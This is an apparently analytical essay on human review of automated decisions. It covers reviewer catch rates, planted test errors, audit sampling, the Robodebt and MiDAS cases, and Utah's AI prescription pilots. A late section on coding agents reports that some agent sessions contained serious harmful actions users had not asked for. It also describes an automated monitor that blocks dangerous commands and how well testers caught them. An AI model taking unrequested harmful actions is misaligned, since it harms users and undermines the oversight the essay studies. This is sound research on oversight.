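Later experiments tested whether people keep a correct first answer after seeing a wrong one from an AI. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people read witness statements and rate three defendants' probability of guilt as low, medium or high. For one defendant, a supposed AI system contradicted the statements. Among people who judged this defendant before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged afterwards. But once the first group had seen the assessment and could change their answers, only 43.2% were right,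 which was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who had seen it at the start. A second experiment, with 260 people and three misleading assessments each, had a similar result: 31.3% of those who judged first got all three right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong assessment outright, while 67 settled on "medium". An officer who can only pay or refuse has no middle option, so the effect may differ in size at an approval gate.

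Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should judge first, the AI should give a second opinion, and someone else should settle any disagreement. This seems sensible because it keeps the first judgement rather than inviting the same person to weaken it. At the benefits office, the software would compare the officer's recorded answer with its own and send mismatches to a colleague. The officer would have to work out each claim from the documents, which takes six minutes instead of 84 seconds, so the office probably has time to do this only for flagged cases.

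Professionals may hold on to their first answers more firmly. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays with an AI that flagged possible findings. Eight of them recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the flags, and they later changed only 70 of 10,560 findings. They reported 65% of the findings the AI had flagged, compared with 71% among radiologists who saw the flags immediately. Diagnosing first did not take measurably longer. Accuracy was 90% for those who diagnosed first and 91% for the others. The AI alone reached 94%, and protecting reviewers from the software's influence does little good when it is more accurate than they are.

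Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, had eight sleep professionals mark brief disruptions in recordings of patients' sleep. Their counts were more accurate when they used AI to check their finished work than when they had it from the start, but checking afterward took longer, and most preferred to have AI from the start. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which three forcing steps did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

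The procedure also fails if reviewers can see the algorithm's output before they review the case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a programme in which radiologists could see, before opening an examination, whether the AI had tagged it as normal. A benefits office that puts claims in a queue called "proposed refusals" has the same problem.

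### A second reviewer

Suppose two officers each catch 60% of errors, and the office changes a proposal if either of them objects. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of errors, so the pair catches 84%. The pair also wrongly changes more correct proposals. If each officer has a false-override rate of 2%, the pair's rate is nearly 4%. Requiring both to object lowers the false-override rate to 0.04%, but the pair then catches only 36% of errors. Many offices would instead send disagreements to a third person.

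The 84% depends on the misses being unrelated. If each officer misses a share m of errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss an error is

m² + ρ·m·(1 − m)

When ρ is 1, the second officer catches nothing the first one missed. Even officers who never speak to each other will have correlated misses if some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose each officer catches 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each still catches 60% overall, but the pair misses 25% of errors instead of the 16% it would miss if their misses were independent.

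Showing both officers the same score raises the correlation further. If the score of 74 leads the first officer to accept the woman's payroll total without checking it, it will probably have the same effect on the second. The file then records two people agreeing with the software, although neither may have added any evidence. At least one of them has to work from the documents without seeing the score. Hiding only the first officer's decision from the second is not enough, because the score still influences both. Two officers who read the same incomplete file will still both lack the information it omits. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye screening, similarly argues that settling disagreements between readers can correct an AI's errors only where the human readers do not share them.

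The EDPS calls review by two people the "four-eyes principle" and describes two forms. In the sequential form, the second person checks the first one's decision. In the parallel form, each person decides without knowing the other's decision, so neither influences the other.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review mammograms from 220 women with the first reader's marks on the screen. The first reader was an AI in about half of the readings and another radiologist in the rest. When first readings were equally right or wrong, the second readers were more likely to reach the correct decision after an AI's reading than after a colleague's. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether a person or an AI had gone first. Their scepticism also led them to dismiss a cancer that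 the AI had correctly marked in 13 readings. All the second readers saw the first reader's marks, so the study cannot show whether they would have done better without them.

Adding a second reviewer to every case can easily cost more than it saves. If either officer can override a proposal in the earlier worked example with a 2% error rate, a fully independent second officer saves another £4.80 a case by catching errors, but adds £4.88 in false overrides and £2 for the review. Among the flagged tenth of cases, where 12% of proposals are wrong, the second officer saves about £22 a case after these costs.

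### Caseloads, written reasons and blame

A limit on daily caseload gives officers time to open the file. Some evidence on the effect of time pressure comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The experts abandoned correct estimates for wrong AI ones at a rate of about 7%. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the AI and made the resulting errors larger. It is hard to say what this implies for a decision to pay or refuse, which is either right or wrong, but it applies more directly to officers who set the amount of a benefit.

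If each officer is limited to 70 full checks a day, reviewing the month's 12,000 proposals would require about nine officers, compared with two at 300 a day. If only the flagged tenth goes to review, one officer can check all 1,200 files in 17 working days. The office also has to decide what happens to cases above the limit, because any that take effect automatically are decided without human approval.

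Written reasons take comparatively little time, but many offices ask for them only when an officer overrides. The EDPS also mentions an explanation for rejected outputs. Since extra paperwork discourages overrides, a better rule would require the same short note for approvals and overrides, citing the evidence, such as "final payslip dated 14 March". At 20 seconds a note, 300 decisions would add 100 minutes of work a day. The office could instead ask for notes on all overrides and a random tenth of approvals, which would take about ten minutes.

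*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists giving reasons for acceptance or rejection among the steps that can reduce overreliance, and warns that stricter steps tend to frustrate people. The experiments described above did not test written reasons separately. Officers may also start pasting the same sentence into every file, so the office should check the notes for repetition.

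Fear of blame also discourages overrides, because an officer who approves a wrong proposal can point to the software. The EDPS recommends that an organisation look for the causes of a failure in the alerts, procedures and workload before it blames the operator. The EDPS offers no trial of this, but it cites a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that shows that employers' wishes influence reviewers. Among 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, reviewers were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put the company's interests first even when nobody had stated them.

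Removing blame will probably increase overrides of every kind, including mistaken ones like those of the bail judges. Officers therefore need protection for overrides they can support with evidence, and the office needs to check how many overrides were right.

### Four outcomes, not one approval rate

A useful log records whether the reviewer catches an error (corrective override), approves an error (detrimental adherence), keeps a correct output (correct adherence) or changes a correct output (detrimental override). These terms come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Lonkar proposes a similar log that also records escalated cases, the time, a reason code and any later correction.

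The 1,760 readings by Sossavi and colleagues are an example of such a log. The table combines first readings by radiologists and by the AI.

| First reading | Second reader left it | Second reader changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (446) | 233 errors approved | 213 errors caught |
| Right (1,314) | 1,246 correct results kept | 68 correct results changed |

The second readers had a catch rate of 48% and a false-override rate of 5.2%, and they reduced wrong results from 446 to 301. At the same rates, reviewing software that was wrong in only 2% of cases would triple the errors, from 20 to about 61 per 1,000 cases. Rates in ordinary screening would differ because cancers were far more common in this set, which the researchers warn may have made the readers more vigilant.

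A log of this kind needs a fifth outcome when there are more than two possible answers: the reviewer rejects a wrong suggestion but replaces it with another wrong answer. In the experiment with meals, participants who saw a wrong suggestion from the start rejected it about a third of the time, but usually chose another wrong ingredient. An override should therefore count as a caught error only after somebody has checked that the replacement is correct.

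Many organisations record only the approval rate, which is

1 − e·c − (1 − e)·f

where e is the software's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false-override rate. When e is 1%, the difference between officers who catch every error and officers who catch none is a single percentage point. Take three officers who each receive 1,000 proposals, of which ten are wrong:

| Officer | Approval rate | Errors caught | Correct results changed | Wrong results at the end |
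|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 99% | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Third | 100% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An approval rate of 99% may be exactly right for a model that is 99% accurate, but a reviewer with that same rate may also be doing only harm. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people can perform well with an accurate system just by complying with it.

The approval rate is more informative when compared with an estimate of the software's error rate. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases and officers override only 0.1%, they catch at most one error in twenty. If it is wrong in 1% of cases and they override 5%, at least four out of five overrides are mistaken.

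Without such an estimate, even a very high rate of agreement is hard to interpret. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Agudo and colleagues cite a figure of 96.8% for officials who use RisCanvi, a tool that rates the risk of prisoners in Catalonia reoffending. Only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials may be approving its ratings blindly, but the 18% covers only the high-risk ratings, and a prisoner with an 18% chance of reoffending could still be a much higher risk than most.

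Comparisons between groups of reviewers are also misleading if the reviewers can choose their cases. Some radiologists in the mammography programme used the AI-supported viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. Comparing the two sets of readings would have meant comparing mostly easy cases with harder ones. A benefits office should assign files at random before comparing officers' override rates.

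### Planted errors

To fill in the log, the office has to know which outputs were wrong. Appeals reveal only some wrongful refusals and hardly any wrongful payments. Rechecking a random sample of files is less biased but slow. If 1% of proposals are wrong, the office must recheck about 5,000 files to find 50 errors, which takes about 500 hours.

Airports have a quicker method for baggage screeners. Threat Image Projection, as the EDPS describes it, inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether they found or missed each one. The benefits office could do the same with invented claims. In one, the payslips might show £1,400 while the proposal is based on £2,800. The software would then cancel the officer's decision so that no letter or payment went out.

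Suppose officers catch 30 of 50 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 60%, and the usual approximation for a 95% interval gives

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 50)

or roughly 46% to 74%. To narrow this to five points either side, the office would need about 370 planted errors. Fifty is too few to rank individuals: an officer who catches 36 out of 50 is not demonstrably better than one who catches 30.

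The office can estimate how many errors officers approved by combining the catch rate with a recheck of real overrides, which are few. Suppose officers override 180 of the month's 12,000 real proposals, and a careful recheck finds that 120 overrides were right and 60 were wrong. If officers catch 60% of errors, there were about 200 errors in total, so they approved about 80. Given the uncertainty in the catch rate, they could have approved from about 40 to 140.

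The recheck alone shows whether review reduces errors. Officers removed 120 errors and added 60, so review reduced the total by 60, whatever the catch rate was. Rechecking these 180 files takes 18 hours at six minutes each. The person who rechecks them should not see the software's proposal or the officer's decision, and the office should mix in some approved cases so that the rechecker cannot assume the officer rejected the proposal in every file.

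Planted errors can give a misleading catch rate if they do not resemble real ones. An office can plant only mistakes it has thought of, and copies of errors that officers caught in the past will be too easy. Suppose the 50 planted errors were half obvious and half subtle, and officers caught 23 of the obvious ones and 7 of the subtle ones, for a measured catch rate of 60%. If four out of five real errors are subtle, the true catch rate is about 41%. This is below the 95% interval, which accounts for chance but not for a poor choice of test cases. Errors that officers approved and that were found only on appeal make better models for planted cases.

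Planting errors also changes how officers review proposals. If 1% of real proposals are wrong and the office plants as many again, officers meet errors twice as often and have more reason to look for them. Airports plant threats to keep screeners alert in this way, but the catch rate may fall if the planting stops. Officers may also override more correct proposals because they suspect a test. If managers punish officers for missing planted errors, they bring back the fear of blame that discourages honest overrides. It would be safer to use the results to compare procedures and plan training, and to recheck overrides of real proposals throughout in case mistaken ones increase.

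### The evidence for the EDPS's recommendations

The EDPS wrote in 2025 that the design of human oversight must follow empirical evidence. The support for its own recommendations varies a good deal.

| Recommendation | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Record a judgement before showing the output | Several experiments: less influence from wrong outputs, but little or no gain in final accuracy in most |
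| Give reviewers enough time | Indirect: Rosbach and colleagues found larger errors under time pressure, but not more frequent ones |
| Add a second reviewer | Partial: Sossavi and colleagues measured corrections by second readers, but did not compare open with blind review |
| Show reviewers examples of failures in training | The EDPS cites a study of process control in which this reduced automation bias |
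| Plant test cases | The EDPS describes their use at airports but gives no trial results |
| Avoid making reviewers scapegoats | The EDPS cites no trial |

Training officers on past failures is one of the cheaper recommendations, and an office that plants errors to test its reviewers will already have the material. Officers could study the cases that most of their colleagues missed, alongside the payslip or letter that should have changed the decision. They would also need some correct proposals that look suspicious, because training only on the software's mistakes could teach them to override too often.

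## Safeguards for running without prior approval

Where the drawbacks of review outweigh its benefits, an office can let decisions take effect without approval and use the reviewers' time for other safeguards. Some limit how many cases a faulty system decides, and others help staff find and repair the damage afterwards.

### Trying the software out

The benefits office can first run the software without acting on its decisions, so that its mistakes harm nobody. For a month, officers decide every claim as before without seeing the software's output, and the office then compares the two sets of decisions. If they differ on 4% of 12,000 claims, a colleague who has seen neither decision rechecks those 480 files, which takes 48 hours at six minutes each. The comparison misses any error that the officers also make, and it can't detect a fault that starts after launch.

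Next, the office can let the software decide a small share of real claims, such as 1%. The office should pick these claims at random, because good results on the simplest claims would be a poor guide to the rest. If the software wrongly refuses 5% of claimants, using it on 1% of claims for a month harms about six people instead of 600. The office still needs a way to put those six cases right.

A hard limit permanently reserves some decisions for people. The office might allow the software to approve payments of up to £1,000 but never to refuse one. Because the software can't refuse payments, its mistakes can cost the office money, but no tenant will lose a flat because of them. Limits work best in a separate program that checks each output, so that a fault in the model can't switch them off. They don't catch errors within the permitted range, such as paying £700 to someone owed £400 when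 the cap is £1,000.

### How long an audit sample takes to find a fault

Suppose a national agency makes 10,000 decisions a day, and auditors check 100 of them at random. Assume for now that they recognise every error. If a fault makes a share p of decisions wrong, the chance that a day's sample of n decisions includes at least one of the errors is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of decisions made wrong | Wrong decisions a day | Chance of finding one in a day's sample | Average days until the first find | Average wrong decisions by then |
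|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 99.4% | 1 | 500 |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 1.6 | 160 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.5% | 10.5 | 105 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1% | 100 | 100 |

The auditors almost always find the largest fault on the first day, but by then it has produced 500 wrong decisions. Smaller faults last longer, and each produces an average of about 100 wrong decisions before it is found, whatever its size, because the auditors check one decision in 100. Doubling the sample would roughly halve that average. However, the 0.1% fault has a 5% chance of going unnoticed for 30 days and affecting 300 people.

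The table also assumes that auditors report on the same day. If they take a week, the 5% fault produces 3,500 wrong decisions before anyone hears about it.

Auditors miss errors, as reviewers do. If they recognise a share r of the errors they see, p in the formula becomes r·p. With r at 60%, the chance of finding the 5% fault in a day is still 95%. For the 0.1% fault, the chance drops to 5.8%, and the average harm rises to about 170 wrong decisions. If the auditors apply the same mistaken rule as the software, r is zero and they will not find the fault with any sample size.

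A single error in a sample also doesn't show that the software has developed a fault. Suppose the software normally gets 2% of decisions wrong, so that a typical daily sample of 100 contains two errors, and the agency investigates whenever a sample contains six or more. Without any new fault, chance alone triggers an investigation on about 1.5% of days. A fault that raises the error rate to 7% triggers one on 71% of days, but a fault that raises it to 2.1% does so on only 1.9% of days, which is too close to the normal rate for anyone to notice. To find a fault that small, the auditors have to notice that the new errors have something in common, or sample more heavily from a group where they suspect trouble, such as people who have just changed jobs.

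The same 100 checks prevent far more harm during a small release. If the software decides only 100 claims a day and auditors check them all, they still take about ten days to find the 0.1% fault, but by then it has harmed about one person instead of 105. An agency in no hurry should therefore keep the release small long enough to find rare faults.

### Stops, reversal and appeal

An automatic stop halts the software when some measurement leaves its normal range. Suppose an agency normally refuses 20% of its 10,000 daily claims. The daily count would typically vary by about 40 above or below 2,000 by chance, so a stop set at 2,120 refusals would rarely trip by accident. Real claims vary more than this, so the agency would probably need a wider margin. A fault that turned 500 payments into refusals would trip the stop the same day. If the letters go out overnight, after the count, the stop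 would prevent all 500 refusals from taking effect. It would not detect a fault that affected only ten payments.

After the system is stopped, someone or something still has to decide the claims. At six minutes each, 10,000 claims a day would occupy about 143 officers, and an agency that automated to save money won't have them available. The agency can go back to an earlier version of the software if the fault is new. Otherwise it has to either keep running a system it knows is faulty or let the queue of claims grow, which also harms people.

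Reversal means that the agency itself finds and corrects every decision that a fault affected. To do this, it needs a record of the system version and data behind each decision. An appeal corrects one decision and relies on the person harmed to spot the error, understand the notice and act in time. If only 5% of people appeal, as Cigna expected for its batch denials, 500 wrongful refusals lead to 25 appeals. If the agency corrects only those 25, the other 475 remain in place, but if it treats 25 similar appeals as evidence of a fault, it can reverse all 500. Appeals are a poor way to find overpayments because hardly anyone appeals against a payment that is too high. Some laws also give people a right to ask for human review, but this too relies on the person harmed to act.

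| Safeguard | What it can prevent or undo | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | All harm from the faults it reveals | Faults that officers share or that start later |
| Small release | Harm to everyone outside the small share | Harm to the people inside it |
| Hard limits | The decisions they forbid | Errors within the limits |
| Audit sample | Further harm, once someone acts on the finding | Harm before the finding |
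| Automatic stop | Harm after the stop | Faults too small to trip it |
| Reversal | Wrong payments, debts and records | Evictions, loans and illness |
| Appeal | The wrong decision in one case | Everyone who does not appeal |

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did enormous harm even though it had a limited release, appeals and eventually a mass reversal. The welfare department wanted to find people it had overpaid. Claimants reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office's data gave yearly totals. As Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains, the scheme divided the yearly total by 26 and automatically raised a debt when the result differed from what the person had reported.

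Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. They earned A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. They truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but income averaging adds A$1,000 to each of those 13 fortnights and produces a debt. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of 'income averaging' lacked basic common sense* points out that averaging assumes stable earnings all year, which is wrong for many people without standard full-time hours, especially students.

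According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the scheme grew from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week by late 2016. A limited release can expose a fault like this only if someone compares the debts with what people earned in each fortnight. Checking that the software divides by 26 correctly would not reveal it.

The department also had many warnings from outside. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging. Any of these could have been a signal to stop. But the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that the government continued until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in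 unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*.

In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging. This did not undo the debts' consequences. People had taken out loans and drawn down their retirement savings to pay, and the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

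An approval gate would have stopped many of the Robodebt debts if officers had to obtain payslips before approving them, but not if they only had to confirm that the average differed from the reported income, because they would then have approved nearly all of them. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, is therefore only half right when he takes the commission's key message to be that there should have been a human in the loop. The staff who were supposed to check the notices often did no proper review at all.

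The rule itself was the main problem. According to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, the commission found that the scheme gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the income provisions of the Social Security Act. A legal review of the rule, by someone with the power to block the launch, could have prevented more wrong debts than approving each notice. The reviewer would have needed that power because, according to Information Age, the illegality was already known.

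### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide claims and accuse people of fraud. The software decided some fraud cases on its own, and flagged others in which staff had some part in the decision. The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and later rechecked its earlier decisions, so reversal rates are available for both kinds of case.

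| Fraud cases | Cases rechecked | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the software alone | More than 20,000 | 93% |
| Flagged by the software, with some staff involvement | 14,454 of about 28,000 | 47.5% |
| Final total, August 2017 | More than 62,000 | About 70% |

The first rate comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The second comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which reported on a review that was about half finished. The final total comes from WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

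Accusations with staff involvement were about half as likely to be wrong, but that difference probably overstates the benefit of an approval gate, because staff are unlikely to have caught that many errors. Suppose they had received the same mix of cases as the software decided alone, with 93 wrong accusations in every 100, and had kept all seven correct ones. They would have had to reject about 87 of the 93 to reach their error rate of 47.5%. The 28,000 accusations that remained would then have come from about 210,000 flagged cases, nearly four times the 53,633 that Michigan Public reports for the whole system. That count may leave out cases that staff dismissed, but a simpler explanation for the lower error rate is that staff handled stronger cases to begin with.

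Even with staff involved, nearly half of the accusations were wrong, and the reasons resemble Robodebt's. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wage data. For example, someone who earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter and nothing afterwards averages $400 a week. If they truthfully report no wages for the last nine weeks, the average makes each of those reports look false. Staff who compare the reports with the average will make the same error as the software. The fault lay partly in a rule that officers and software shared, and an approval gate could have prevented these errors only if it required officers to look up the weekly wages.

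A very small audit would have revealed the problem. The software alone decided more than 20,000 of the rechecked cases in about 22 months, or roughly 30 a day. Because 93% of those decisions were wrong, an auditor who checked three of them against real weekly wages would almost certainly have found an error.

The agency's record on appeal was another warning sign. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. An automatic stop tied to that figure would have tripped early. But few of the people accused could use their right to appeal. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give them proper notice in time. The final review covered 62,000 cases, all from people who had not appealed, and the agency reversed about 44,000 of them.

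The agency planned to refund more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency. The agency had already taken the most important decision away from the software in 2015 by reserving fraud findings for trained staff, a hard limit in the terms used above. MiDAS stayed in use much longer, and in December 2023 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) was still designing a replacement.

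### Approval of software changes

The best-known argument for fewer gates comes from software engineering. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now at Google, surveys people who build and run software. Its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report found that organisations which required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes delivered software more slowly, and found no evidence that their changes failed less often. DORA recommends having a colleague review each change while the work is under way and using automated tests to catch most faults.

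This is useful evidence against approval by people far from the work, but weak evidence against approval in general. A colleague's review is also a gate if the change can't go out without it. The findings come from surveys, so the organisations may have been slow and troubled first and added approval boards in response. A team that releases a faulty change can also often restore the previous version within minutes, with no lasting damage. The benefits office can restore its old formula just as quickly, but that doesn't return the flat the tenant lost because of the new formula. The comparison therefore fits a small release of a new model version better than it fits a decision to refuse someone benefits.

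Some technology companies now criticise repeated approvals more generally. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, compares people who approve an AI system's actions with hospital staff who hear false alarms all day and eventually stop responding. Amazon prefers automated limits, narrow permissions and complete records of what each system did and for whom. Hembree notes that Amazon earns money when customers run many AI agents without waiting for human approval. Brandwine's argument agrees with the evidence on rare errors, but he adds no measurements.

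### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has a written plan for moving from approving each case to auditing samples in medicine. Doctronic, an AI company, runs a chatbot that renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, a task the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. In October 2025, the state waived some of its rules for 12 months, and the service launched in January 2026. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the aim as easing doctor shortages and reducing the cost of getting a renewal.

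The plan is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite its title. It originally had these phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews each renewal after it has gone out.
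3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals every month.

The same hard limits apply in every phase. The software may renew only drugs on a list of 192, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. Even in the later phases, a pharmacist handles each renewal and can see that it came from an AI, but may know little about the patient's recent health.

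If physicians review 250 renewals and find none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 reviews with none found, that upper limit falls to 0.24%. In the last phase, physicians review only a sample. With a 5% sample, about 20 dangerous renewals are issued for each one that reaches a reviewer, and with a 10% sample, about ten. The company can cancel a wrong renewal once someone finds it, but a monthly check may come after the patient has taken several weeks of tablets.

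The state has since made the first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, physicians must now review 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before that group can move on, and the state has to agree. This is a clear improvement, because 250 renewals of a cholesterol drug are little evidence about renewals of blood thinners, and both drug types are on the list. If the groups match the nine classes in that list, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide.

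Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. When the software passed a case on for clinical reasons instead of renewing, physicians agreed 69% of the time and otherwise thought it was too cautious.

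The 97% figure is generous because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had doubted, which could raise the score but never lower it. A fairer test would also send some of the approved renewals to a second physician. Doctronic also used its own doctors as reviewers, though the state has started an independent review.

The 91% is hard to judge without knowing how often physicians agree with one another. Suppose a physician is right 95% of the time and the software 98%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would agree on only about 93% of yes-or-no decisions, even though the software is more accurate. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, states that reviewers agree with the software as often as with each other. That is reassuring about ordinary cases, but agreement rates are of little use for judging rare, dangerous ones.

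Later pilots have explicit pass marks. Legion, which renews psychiatric drugs, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests, so five disagreements would mean failure. It then needs more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's 91% would fail both stages. The benchmarks listed in Doctronic's original plan include agreement with physicians but no pass mark.

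In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). This addresses the concern only for the first phase, because the purpose of the pilot is to find out whether that review can end.

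According to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), doctors were still reviewing all refills in July, and the company expected to switch to full automation soon. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and the pilot can continue only if the state extends it.

Utah has gone further with another company. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that Nolla Health's AI may write first-time prescriptions for acne. The state began with a stronger gate, requiring two independent physicians to approve each prescription before it goes out. To advance, the system needs at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and must not have missed any case that its rules should have blocked. A severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours and automatically returns the service to full physician review.

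### Approval habits with coding agents

Users of coding agents have been giving up approval of each action, though no regulator planned this. A coding agent is an AI program that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, originally asked for permission before each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who see many such requests stop paying close attention.

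In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%, according to a summary in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the change may come from users who already preferred a more independent agent and adjusted the settings as they learned what it could do. The interruption rate also does not measure how many dangerous actions users stopped in time.

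In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code so that an automated check, instead of the user, reviews each action in new sessions on most individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October it began extending this to most of its other Claude apps. Customers on the Enterprise plan get notice before their default changes.

Anthropic supported the decision with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, as Bainbridge's account of monitoring would predict.

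Keeping human approval alongside the automated check would have added almost nothing. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed, for a total of 943, or 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the software's, they should have caught about 16 of the remaining 116, so the commands that got past the software were also harder for people to spot.

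The comparison has limits. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when it runs longer without interruption. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. The 89% is a catch rate, and Anthropic does not report how often the check blocks safe commands by mistake.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

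Auto mode keeps several of the other safeguards. The check is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending private code to an outside destination. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. A plan arrives once, when the user still has a fresh idea of what the work should achieve, whereas requests to approve single actions may arrive dozens of times in an afternoon. Users may reject a plan simply because they want something different, so the 39% does not measure how often they catch errors. It does suggest that people who click through routine requests will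 still exercise judgement when asked a question they can answer.

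## What the law counts as human involvement, and who is held responsible

A person who clicks "approve" for the hundredth time in an afternoon has formally taken part in the decision, but laws in Europe and the United States differ on whether that is enough to count as human involvement. One example is enough to compare them. A retailer uses software that scores job applicants' written answers from 0 to 100 and labels each score red, amber or green. One applicant scores 31, which is red. The software cannot reject anyone, so a recruiter opens the list, glances at the label for three seconds and clicks "reject" without reading the answers.

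The recruiter's click is an approval gate because the rejection cannot take effect without it, and under Baum and Laux's causal test the recruiter is indispensable. But a person can be indispensable without being meaningfully involved, and under most of these laws the applicant's rights depend on whether the involvement was meaningful.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of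 view and contest the decision.

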